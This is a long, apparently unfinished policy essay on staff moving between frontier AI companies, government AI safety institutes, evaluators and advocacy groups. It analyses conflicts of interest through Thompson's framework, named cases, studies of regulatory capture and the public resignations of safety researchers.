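# Staff Moves, Conflicts of Interest and the Credibility of AI Risk Warnings

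## The organisations, the people who move between them, and what a conflict of interest is

Specialists in AI safety and AI policy form a small profession, and many of them change employers every few years. A researcher might test models at a company, join a government institute that tests the same company's models, and later advise a group that campaigns for stricter laws. Political scientists use the term "revolving door" for this movement of people between an industry and the bodies that regulate, test or criticise it. As a result, much of what the public hears about AI's dangers comes from people who work, or used to work, for the companies that build it. Some of them own shares in those companies, some hope for a job there, and some are paid by a donor with firm views on the subject.

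### Four kinds of employer

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; and Google DeepMind, the maker of Gemini. Their safety staff study or reduce the harm the models could do. For example, they check whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and they design training and monitoring methods to prevent that. Other employees work on making the models more capable, but the two kinds of work overlap. Geoffrey Irving, who led safety teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that safety work inside the companies also speeds up AI progress as a whole.

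Policy staff handle a company's dealings with governments, its stance on new laws and its public positions. Contacts can matter as much as expertise in these jobs. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta chose Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, to lead its AI policy efforts partly because she gets on with Trump's technology advisers.

Several governments have set up bodies to examine frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the science ministry, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. It cannot order a company to do anything, and its researchers do not learn how the companies train their top models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top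 team* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the government named Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser, as the institute's director.

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes. Its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), it has no permanent head, and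 two former officials described a recent request that its staff report informally to a White House office.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) notes that the EU AI Office evaluates general-purpose models much as the British and American bodies do, but also regulates the European Union's whole AI market. The paper also reports a criticism of the institutes without regulatory powers, which is that their close relationship with industry makes them productive but might make them somewhat less impartial.

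Evaluators are outside organisations that test AI companies' models or audit their safety practices. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete unaided. Like most of the government institutes, evaluators need a company's cooperation to examine a model before its release.

Advocacy groups with opposing aims try to change laws and public opinion. The Center for AI Safety publicises the risk of catastrophe, while Leading the Future, a political fund with money from AI investors and executives, backs candidates who favour light regulation. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has been an especially prominent funder of those who warn about AI risk. Its money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, spent most of a year at the US institute. He afterwards gave a talk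 at FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, called *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025), in which he guessed correctly that his hosts had Open Philanthropy money and remarked that this was usually a safe bet.

American law lets universities and foundations pay the salaries of people who work as full-time federal employees, and Reich himself was on loan from Stanford. The practice draws suspicion when the payer has a stake in policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that a senior technology adviser in Joe Biden's White House used a little-known hiring law to bring in staff, and that both he and they had ties to a nonprofit whose funder was a major investor in Anthropic. Some critics called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

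### Who moves, and in which direction

All of these employers want people who know frontier models from working on them and can explain them to outsiders. Such people are scarce, largely because the experience is hard to get outside a frontier company. Nobody else trains models of that size, and the companies keep their methods secret, so a government that wants to know how the work is done has to hire someone who has done it. Irving, who joined the British institute in April 2024, found that every part of safety work was short of staff and that the shortage was worst in the technical work closest to policy, particularly among senior researchers. Governments have loosened their pay rules to compete. The AI Security Institute's careers page offers technical recruits a "technical talent allowance" on top of their base salary. In Washington, Reich considered it one of his main qualifications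 that he cost the government nothing.

Movement from companies into government is therefore common. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she became the British institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Elizabeth Kelly moved in the other direction. She was the founding director of the US institute, which under her reached agreements to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She is now Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic, according to her Concordia biography (*Elizabeth Kelly*). The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, keeps a running list of such moves by former Biden officials, first published in August 2026 (Beaty, 2026, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*).

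People also leave companies for evaluators and advocacy groups, and some move the other way. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, while Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. Moves between rival companies are the most ordinary. Irving went from OpenAI to DeepMind, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

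People can also lose a post because of where they used to work. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the US centre, but soon replaced him. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported only that the department had decided to go in another direction. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that he was replaced after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

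### What counts as a conflict of interest

Critics of such moves usually allege a conflict of interest, often without defining the term. The most useful definition comes from Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, who in 1993 distinguished two kinds of interest a professional may have. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as a patient's health or the soundness of a piece of research. Secondary interests are the other things the professional may want, above all money, but also promotion, recognition, or a favour for a friend or relative. Thompson's later restatement, *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009), defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances reasonably believed to create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will influence judgement about the primary one more than it should.

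On this definition, a conflict of interest lies in a person's circumstances and exists whether or not it affects their judgement, so pointing one out is not an accusation. There is also nothing wrong with wanting money or a career. Thompson did not think money was more corrupting than ambition or loyalty, but rules concentrate on it because it is easier to measure. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which builds on Thompson's work, adds that even small gifts may influence decisions, and that people may be unaware of the influence.

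This is why "I would never let it affect me" is a weak reply. The speaker may be wrong about his own motives, and outsiders have no practical way to check them. Harsha's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest* summarises a later article in which Thompson and Archon Fung describe politicians of both American parties, or their allies, using versions of this defence.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson measured by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. Influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large relative to normal pay in the profession, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person has more freedom to decide. The potential harm depends on what is at stake and how many people the decision affects, and it is smaller if independent reviewers can catch a bad decision.

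Conflicts of interest are easy to confuse with several related ideas. Bias is an actual lean in someone's judgement. It can come from temperament or training without any secondary interest, and a person with a glaring conflict of interest may show no bias. Corruption occurs when someone puts a secondary interest ahead of their duty, as when an official takes a bribe. Disagreement can arise without any difference in interests. Two researchers with identical pay and prospects can read the same test results and differ about the danger. The National Academies also distinguish a conflict of obligation, in which two duties collide. A safety researcher faces one if she has promised confidentiality but believes the public ought to know about a hazard, and disclosing her finances would not resolve it.

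### Three test cases

A safety researcher who helps decide whether a model is fit for release, and who owns shares in the company, has a conflict of interest. She owes her employer and the public an accurate judgement of the danger, but a finding that delays the release could make her poorer. The conflict is more serious if her shares are worth ten years' salary than if they are worth a month's. It is also more serious if she designs the tests or summarises the results for executives, because she then has much more room to shade the findings than an engineer who runs a fixed set of tests. Outside review helps if the reviewers do not depend on the company's goodwill. If she resigns, keeps her shares and speaks in public about the company's safety record, she still has a conflict of interest, because she owes her listeners an accurate account and still gains or loses money with the share price.

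Conflicts of interest are harder to judge when an official only hopes for a company job, because other people can't observe that hope. Thompson would limit the charge of a conflict of interest to circumstances that past experience has shown to be risky and that reasonable people can assess from public facts. Private ambition doesn't meet those conditions, but a pattern of officials joining the companies they dealt with could. The usual evidence is timing. Dan Driscoll joined OpenAI two months after he resigned as US Army Secretary, and *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported a professor's view that the job could raise conflict-of-interest concerns.

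Timing alone is weak evidence, though. It matters more whether the official, while in office, had discretion over something the company wanted, and whether a job there was already a realistic prospect. Kelly's case meets the first condition. As Reich explained, voluntary testing suits the companies, which can say that outsiders check their work and may gain some protection if a disaster leads to claims against them. The dates are little help with the second condition, because Kelly left in February 2025, just after a change of administration, when many officials were leaving anyway. Neither her move nor Driscoll's shows that an official favoured a future employer.

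It is hard to say what a campaigner owes, and to whom, when her salary depends on donors who fear AI. As a declared advocate, she owes her audience honesty but hardly balance, and the audience can allow for her one-sidedness. Once she testifies as an expert or publishes research, she owes an impartial judgement, and her salary becomes a secondary interest because she might lose her job if she concludes that the risk is small. An analyst paid by AI investors has the same kind of conflict, since he might lose his job if he concludes that the risk is large.

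The campaigner's own fear of AI is not a conflict of interest, because it is a belief and the harm she fears would fall on everyone. If such a stake counted, nobody could speak about catastrophic risk without a conflict of interest. Fung and Thompson describe a real case of this overreach, in which ethics rules barred an education economist from policy work on federal student loans because she was still repaying one herself, as tens of millions of Americans are. Donors also tend to pick people who already agree with them, so the campaigner's salary may explain why she has a platform but not why she holds her view.

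### Warnings and the people who give them

AI risk messaging consists of public statements about how dangerous AI is. It includes resignation letters, such as the post in which Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. It also includes testimony to legislatures, the published findings of government institutes, and essays and appeals from AI companies. *AISN #81*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that the companies' chief executives called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's post (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Statements that the danger is exaggerated count too. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and David Sacks, Trump's appointee for AI policy, has spoken of a "doomer industrial complex". Both remarks appear in Platformer's *The Trump administration's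 AI doomer moment*, a column whose author first discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

Few people who hear these statements can check them. The British institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and the US centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, although NIST still issues its draft guidance for comment. Listeners therefore rely on what they know about the speaker, and the same fact can count for or against that person. Burns apparently lost a government post in April because he had worked at Anthropic. Five months later, the Associated Press put the company's name first in the headline of *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026), which brought Coxon's warning to a wider public. How far should the source of a warning count for or against it, when the people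 best placed to know so often have something to gain or lose?

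## Moves between AI companies and governments

### From Washington to the companies

The Revolving Door Project's tracker of former Biden staff is the fullest count of officials who have gone into the AI industry. Beaty put the number at 98 on 3 August 2026. By 12 August it had passed 100, and the project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) gave figures for the largest employers of these former staff: 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. Katrina Mulligan, for example, held a senior post at the Defense Department and now heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies.

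The compilers searched for people who had held senior executive-branch posts under Biden and who now work for an AI company or sit on its board. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They defined the industry broadly, including chip makers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, consultancies and investors in AI startups. More than half the people on the list work somewhere other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

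The tracker lists a hundred names but gives no figure to compare that with. A president fills roughly 4,000 posts by political appointment, and officials have always left for law firms, banks and universities when an administration ends. Finding out whether the AI industry hires unusually many of them would require the same count for those other employers and for earlier administrations, but the Revolving Door Project looked only at Biden's. The project is also a campaigning body, and its newsletter argues that a future Democratic administration should keep these people out of senior posts, above all in AI policy and procurement. This is more a reason to doubt its interpretation than the names, because readers can check the individual entries. Beaty calls it "revealing" that former officials choose to help AI companies gain political power, but accepts that the Trump administration's attacks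 on the civil service may have pushed some of them out of government.

The companies recruit Republicans as well. Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, counted at least two former Trump officials who had joined Anthropic by October 2026 and at least three who had joined OpenAI. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in February, after what the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* described as tensions with the White House over regulation. Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, became Anthropic's head of frontier compute strategy in September. Thomas Lind left the Office of the National Cyber Director, where he handled AI policy, for OpenAI's national security policy team.

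Dean Ball is the best known of these recruits. He was a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, then held a fellowship at a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, before moving to OpenAI. His starting date there was 6 July 2026, according to Dina (*OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, 2026). Outlook Business (*OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*) reported that his new team deals with catastrophic risk, labour market disruption, self-improving AI systems, and relations between frontier companies and governments. Ball had often criticised both the industry and the government, and he told Axios (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026) that the job was a chance to shape a new kind of institution. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said he expected disagreements. The AI Action Plan set policy for the whole industry,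 and nothing reported about Ball's move suggests that he tilted the plan towards OpenAI.

In Eastmoney, Michelle Nie Duncan, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, gave two explanations for the hiring. Companies know the administration has many ways to pressure them, including federal contracts and export controls, and have seen it use them against Anthropic. Officials may see a better chance of shaping AI governance from inside a company than from inside the government. She added that some want to be present for what could be the largest initial public offerings in history.

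Recruits from the intelligence agencies guard the companies' secrets, work that would be needed even if no law on AI were in prospect. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into how the companies protect themselves from espionage. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent almost 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. More senior appointments are harder to classify. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board, and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council. Both men have security expertise and know the officials who buy AI for the government.

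### From the companies into government, and back again

Paul Christiano has moved in both directions. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on methods for making models do what people intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. When he joined the US institute in 2024, he gave up his place on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the committee that oversees its safety and security.

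Paul Christiano stayed in government when he was appointed to OpenAI's board. A footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement describes him as a senior technical adviser who will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. The appointment has not obviously softened his views. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports his warning that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

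Tino Cuéllar, a Stanford law professor and former judge, co-led the working group on frontier AI that advised California. He joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026 and has since stepped down to join the company itself, as Anthropic announced.

Elizabeth Kelly's move from the US institute to Anthropic caused her no visible trouble in Washington. Collin Burns moved from Anthropic to the institute, and his time at the company was a liability. Anonymous officials told the Washington Post, in a report excerpted by Slashdot (2026), that the White House had forced him out. Two people said officials were worried that he had worked for a company that had been fighting the administration for months, and one of them added that some senior figures had not heard of his selection in advance. Those accounts suggest a political feud at least as much as a conflict of interest. Axios' *Scoop*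 (2026) reported that Chris Fall, the scientist who took the job instead, resigned after three months.

The same White House was more lenient with David Sacks, who came from venture capital and kept much of his portfolio while advising Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses him of steering policy to the industry's benefit. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in particular matters that affect their own finances, unless they first receive a waiver. The government can grant one only if it finds that the interest is too small, relative to the job, to be likely to affect the official's integrity. Sacks received two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, he and his firm had sold more than $200 million of digital assets before he started the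 job.

In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, at least 449 of them in companies with some tie to AI. It also reported that his public filings did not give the value of the stakes he had kept. Sacks called the article a hoax. The count alone does not show how serious his conflict of interest was, because hundreds of small holdings may matter less than one large one. Under Thompson's tests, the missing value is important, and so is Sacks's wide discretion. By June 2026 he was stepping back from daily work, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). That September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top adviser to Trump and quoted him as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

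In Britain, the people moving from AI companies into government have mostly been technical staff. Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung are among the researchers who joined the AI Security Institute after working at frontier companies. Those moving from government to AI companies have been politicians and their advisers. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as Prime Minister, became a paid part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. George Osborne, a former Chancellor, works for OpenAI.

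Sunak needed advice from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which reviewed the jobs that former ministers took. ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) found no sign that the job was a reward for what he did in office. Sunak had met Anthropic's chief executive at one round-table discussion, had held no meeting with the company alone, and had made no decision specific to it. Much of his inside knowledge was out of date after fourteen months and a change of government. The committee was more worried that he could give Anthropic access to government, because the company had a large interest in British policy at a time of heavy lobbying over AI rules.

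The committee therefore set conditions. For two years after leaving office, Sunak could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, initiate contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids and contracts connected with it. He had to limit his work to strategy, economics and geopolitics. He was also barred, with no end date, from using privileged information from his time in office. Sunak said he would give the pay to a charity that he and his wife had set up, which reduces his financial interest but not the access Anthropic might gain. He left office in July 2024, so the two-year limits ended in July 2026, ten months after the committee's letter. As a sitting member of Parliament, he remains under a separate ban on paid lobbying.

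Matt Clifford's case was more contentious because he tried to hold a government post and a company job at once. He wrote the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, a job that involves dealing with governments, and said he would stay at ARIA, which buys AI services from Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, the business department had reviewed the overlap and approved a plan under which Clifford would step back wherever a conflict could arise. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the company's defence that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on purchases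 and research programmes.

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the overlap "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). Three days later Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA. Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* that Clifford had agreed to stay until 6 November, at the government's request, while it looked for a successor. Nobody has accused him of acting improperly, but under the definition in the previous section, holding both posts was itself a conflict of interest.

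### How a move could change policy

A former official can get a company a hearing. Many Washington lobbyists once worked for a member of Congress, and *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, estimates what such connections are worth. It compares the revenue lobbyists brought in before and after a senator they had worked for left the Senate. The departure removed the connection but left the lobbyist's ability and knowledge of Congress unchanged. Comparing their earnings with other people's would not have isolated the connection's effect, because talented people may both get jobs with senators and attract rich clients. Revenue fell by 24 per cent. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees.

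Clients were evidently paying for the connection, but also for other things, since about three quarters of the revenue survived. The study did not measure whether they got the policies they wanted. Wei, Ezell and colleagues describe two suggestive cases in AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. In the first, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, went to work on policy at Microsoft. When Schumer convened his first forum on AI in 2023, Microsoft was the only company with two representatives there. The second case is Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding Mistral, a French AI company, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

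People who move also take knowledge with them. A researcher from OpenAI can tell a government institute which tests a company is likely to have tuned its model to pass, and an official who joins OpenAI can explain how a draft rule will move through a department. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy has argued that taking detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. Unlike access, knowledge may benefit society. A regulation can fail to protect anyone if the people who wrote it do not understand it, and a company is more likely to follow a rule it understands.

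A shared outlook is harder to observe. Someone who has spent five years at a frontier company may take for granted, without any thought of gain, that the technology must advance quickly or that the company's own safety policy is the natural starting point for a law. These assumptions need not favour light regulation, because many safety staff take for granted that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The Washington Examiner complained that the nonprofit-linked staff in Biden's White House pushed for policies Anthropic supported. Jason Matheny, the adviser who hired them, had been the founding director of a Georgetown University research centre, and one of his recruits, Benjamin Buchanan, came from there. An investor's money may have influenced their position, but people who had worked together on the same questions could well have reached the same view without it.

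The most troubling possibility is that officials go easy on a company because they would like to work there. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found strong signs of this at the US patent office. They used records of individual applications to compare how patent examiners treated their future employers and other applicants. The examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also lenient towards other firms that might plausibly have hired them, which suggests that the hope of a job was enough. They were most lenient in years when the firms were recruiting. Later inventors cited the resulting patents less, which suggests that examiners were approving weaker inventions.

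By contrast, Ed deHaan and colleagues found in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) that lawyers who left the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for private law firms had, overall, achieved tougher results than their colleagues. If they had been going easy on defendants to win jobs at these firms, their results should have been weaker. The study traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases of misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007, using measures such as the penalties collected and whether the commission named the chief executive as a defendant. Law firms that defend clients against the SEC want to hire lawyers who have shown they can prosecute well. However, the study found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

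The two results are compatible. A patent examiner pleases a future employer by granting its application, whereas an SEC lawyer shows his skill by winning cases against other parties. The likely effect of job prospects on an official's behaviour therefore depends on what the employer values. An evaluator at the US or UK institute probably resembles the SEC lawyer, since frontier companies value people who can find dangerous flaws in models, and a researcher who overlooked them would look incompetent. Officials who award contracts, grant export licences or write exemptions are closer to the patent examiner, because a company gains directly from a favourable decision. These analogies are no substitute for evidence about AI. The patent office makes thousands of similar decisions a year, which lets economists detect a small bias, while governments make few decisions about frontier AI and hardly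 any two are alike.

### Whether AI companies have captured policy

Critics often describe these moves as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself at the public's expense. Wei and colleagues set a demanding standard for this charge, requiring a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through an identifiable channel. This standard excludes bad policies that companies had no part in and good policies that they lobbied for successfully. A list of job changes, however long, cannot meet it because the list shows only a possible channel of influence.

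In January and February 2024 the lead author held 17 interviews with AI policy specialists, mainly in the United States, from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None of them worked for a company developing general-purpose models at the time. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials regard as important, came up most often, in 15 interviews. One example is arguing that regulation would help China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, the funding or steering of academic research in 10, and companies' control over what outsiders learn about their models in 9. Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives came up in 7, as did companies' influence on the media.

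The revolving door was not on that list of leading channels, and the interviewees disagreed about its importance. Some thought it a minor issue in AI, while others expected it to grow once laws were in force. One said that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first rules, for their connections, and thought the scale could approach that of the defence industry. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, although scholars have argued that financial regulators came to identify with banks.

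Most interviewees did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy, although many were uneasy about how much influence companies had. They mainly feared rules that were too weak or absent. Only three discussed the idea, common in public debate, that large companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. Seventeen interviews can show which channels of influence well-informed people consider important, but they don't measure how much any channel changes policy. The interviews also predate nearly every hire described in this section, including those of all the Trump officials and of the Biden officials who left when the administration changed.

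### What the rules cover

Governments can require officials to sell an investment (divestment), stay out of decisions that could affect it (recusal), or wait before taking certain jobs or lobbying former colleagues (a cooling-off period).

Divestment removes a financial interest completely, so ethics officials tend to prefer it for large holdings. It does not remove friendships, convictions or the wish for a future job. It can also be costly or impossible for people whose wealth is in a private company, since there may be no ready buyer for the shares. A waiver avoids the need to sell but leaves the conflict in place, and Sacks's case shows how important it then is that outsiders can see what the official still owns. Disclosure alone is weaker still. In 2024 a member of the public asked the British science department (DSIT) about shares that Clifford and another government adviser held in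 Faculty, an AI company. DSIT's *Response* (2024) records the department's earlier statement that both men had declared all relevant conflicts to its most senior civil servant, but that statement gave the public little idea of what the department did with the information.

Recusal works best when the conflict affects a small and separable part of a job. American law requires it for job-seeking as well as for owning shares. An official who is negotiating for a job with a company must stay out of particular matters that affect the company's finances. An official who only hopes for an offer may still work on those matters, although the patent examiners' record suggests that the hope of a job can also influence decisions. The law also does not normally require recusal from policy so broad that it affects a large and varied group of people.

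Clifford could have recused himself whenever ARIA discussed its contract with Anthropic, but he would still have known about the agency's research plans. In her letter to the minister, Onwurah asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing to the company, "intentional or otherwise", and whether the government thought any conflict was too serious for recusal to solve. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), a letter from its chair Liam Byrne, pressed ministers to publish their assessment and to say whether they would review the rules on moves to big technology companies.

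Cooling-off periods are meant to limit former officials' access to government. In the United States, senior officials may not lobby their former department for a year, and the most senior face a two-year limit. No former official may ever represent a company before the government on a specific contract or case that they handled personally. Most can still join the company the day after they leave and advise its lobbyists on whom to approach and what to say. Biden made his appointees sign a pledge with stricter limits, which Trump revoked on the first day of his second term. The conditions on Sunak's job restricted the advice he could give inside the company more than American law would have. But ACOBA had no power to punish anyone who ignored it. The Civil Service Commission's *Petitgas, Franck* records that ACOBA closed in October 2025, when other bodies took over its work.

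Tighter rules would make it harder for governments to hire experts, because expertise in frontier models is so scarce outside the companies. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that hardly any credible leaders on AI policy were both independent of the industry and unlikely to join it after leaving government. A researcher may turn down a government job if she expects to be unemployed for two years afterwards, which is long enough for much of her technical knowledge to go out of date. A government that refused to hire from the companies would have to rely on what they chose to tell it, which is one of the channels of influence the interviewees feared. As a long-term remedy, Wei and colleagues propose building up technical expertise in government and civil society, with funding independent of the industry.

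That argument is strong against long employment bans but much weaker against rules on holding two posts at once. If the British government had told Clifford at the outset to choose between ARIA and Anthropic, it would have lost a chair it lost within days anyway. Christiano's knowledge is much harder to replace, but to keep him while he sits on OpenAI's board, the US centre has had to take him off every evaluation, including those of other companies' models. The centre exists largely to evaluate models, so the government has kept him as an adviser but given up his help with the work for which it most needed him.

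## Public resignations and what the leavers said

Most people who leave a frontier AI company say little publicly about why. In a public resignation, the leaver publishes their reasons for going and criticises the employer or the industry in doing so. A few such statements have reached millions of people.

The usual terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is going wrong can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes them slower to leave and more willing to complain. Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation then loses its most effective critics. But managers can safely ignore complaints from people who will obviously never leave.

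An organisation can also harm people after they leave it. Hirschman's example was parents who take their child out of a failing state school. They still have to live among the people it educates, so they have a reason to keep complaining. Someone who quits an AI company because its products might kill everyone has a similar reason, and many of these leavers have kept talking for years.

### Where the leavers went

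Some leavers founded their own AI companies. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues, and they set up Anthropic in 2021. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, they criticised OpenAI's lack of focus on safety and wanted to develop AI in a controlled way. Anthropic gave safety-minded researchers a company of their own, but it also added a strong competitor to the race that later leavers complained about. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence.

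Others joined a rival. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, moved to Anthropic within weeks of resigning in May 2024, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed him in August. A third group went to organisations that check on the AI companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, founded AVERI, which promotes outside audits of frontier AI companies. His former colleague Steven Adler is at Guidelight, which works on standards.

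Leike evidently believed that someone should keep building frontier models, but with different priorities. A few others left the industry altogether. Jacob Coxon had tried moving from OpenAI to Anthropic, and he concluded that neither company was acting responsibly.

| Leaver | Announced | Job | Central claim | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 | Senior researcher, Google | AI is advancing much faster than he expected and could become catastrophic | Speaking independently |
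| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Governance researcher, OpenAI | OpenAI would not behave responsibly as its models approached human ability | AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Head of alignment, OpenAI | Safety had come second to products | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Head of a policy team, OpenAI | No company is ready for human-level AI, and nor is the world | AVERI |
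| Steven Adler | January 2025 | Safety researcher, OpenAI | The race is a gamble, and no company has solved alignment | Guidelight |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | The world is in peril, and values are hard to act on | Studying poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig | February 2026 | Research scientist, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT endangers users' trust | Fellowship at Harvard |
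| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic are gambling with people's lives | Out of the industry |
| Joe Benton | September 2026 | Safety researcher, Anthropic | Competition makes every company neglect safety | METR |
| David Robinson | October 2026 | Lead writer of safety reports, OpenAI | OpenAI's culture is broken | — |

### Warnings about the technology

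Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recounts that Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about risk. Hinton's research on neural networks later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. He had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did, and he has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. He said that Google had acted responsibly, and the company replied that it remained committed to a responsible approach.

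Brundage and Adler also directed their warnings at the whole field. Meyer (2024) reports in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Brundage's team at OpenAI worked on policies to help the company and society prepare for more powerful AI. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Adler, who had spent four years at OpenAI, said that "no lab has a solution to AI alignment today" and that racing makes it less likely that anyone will find one in time (Fortune, 2025).

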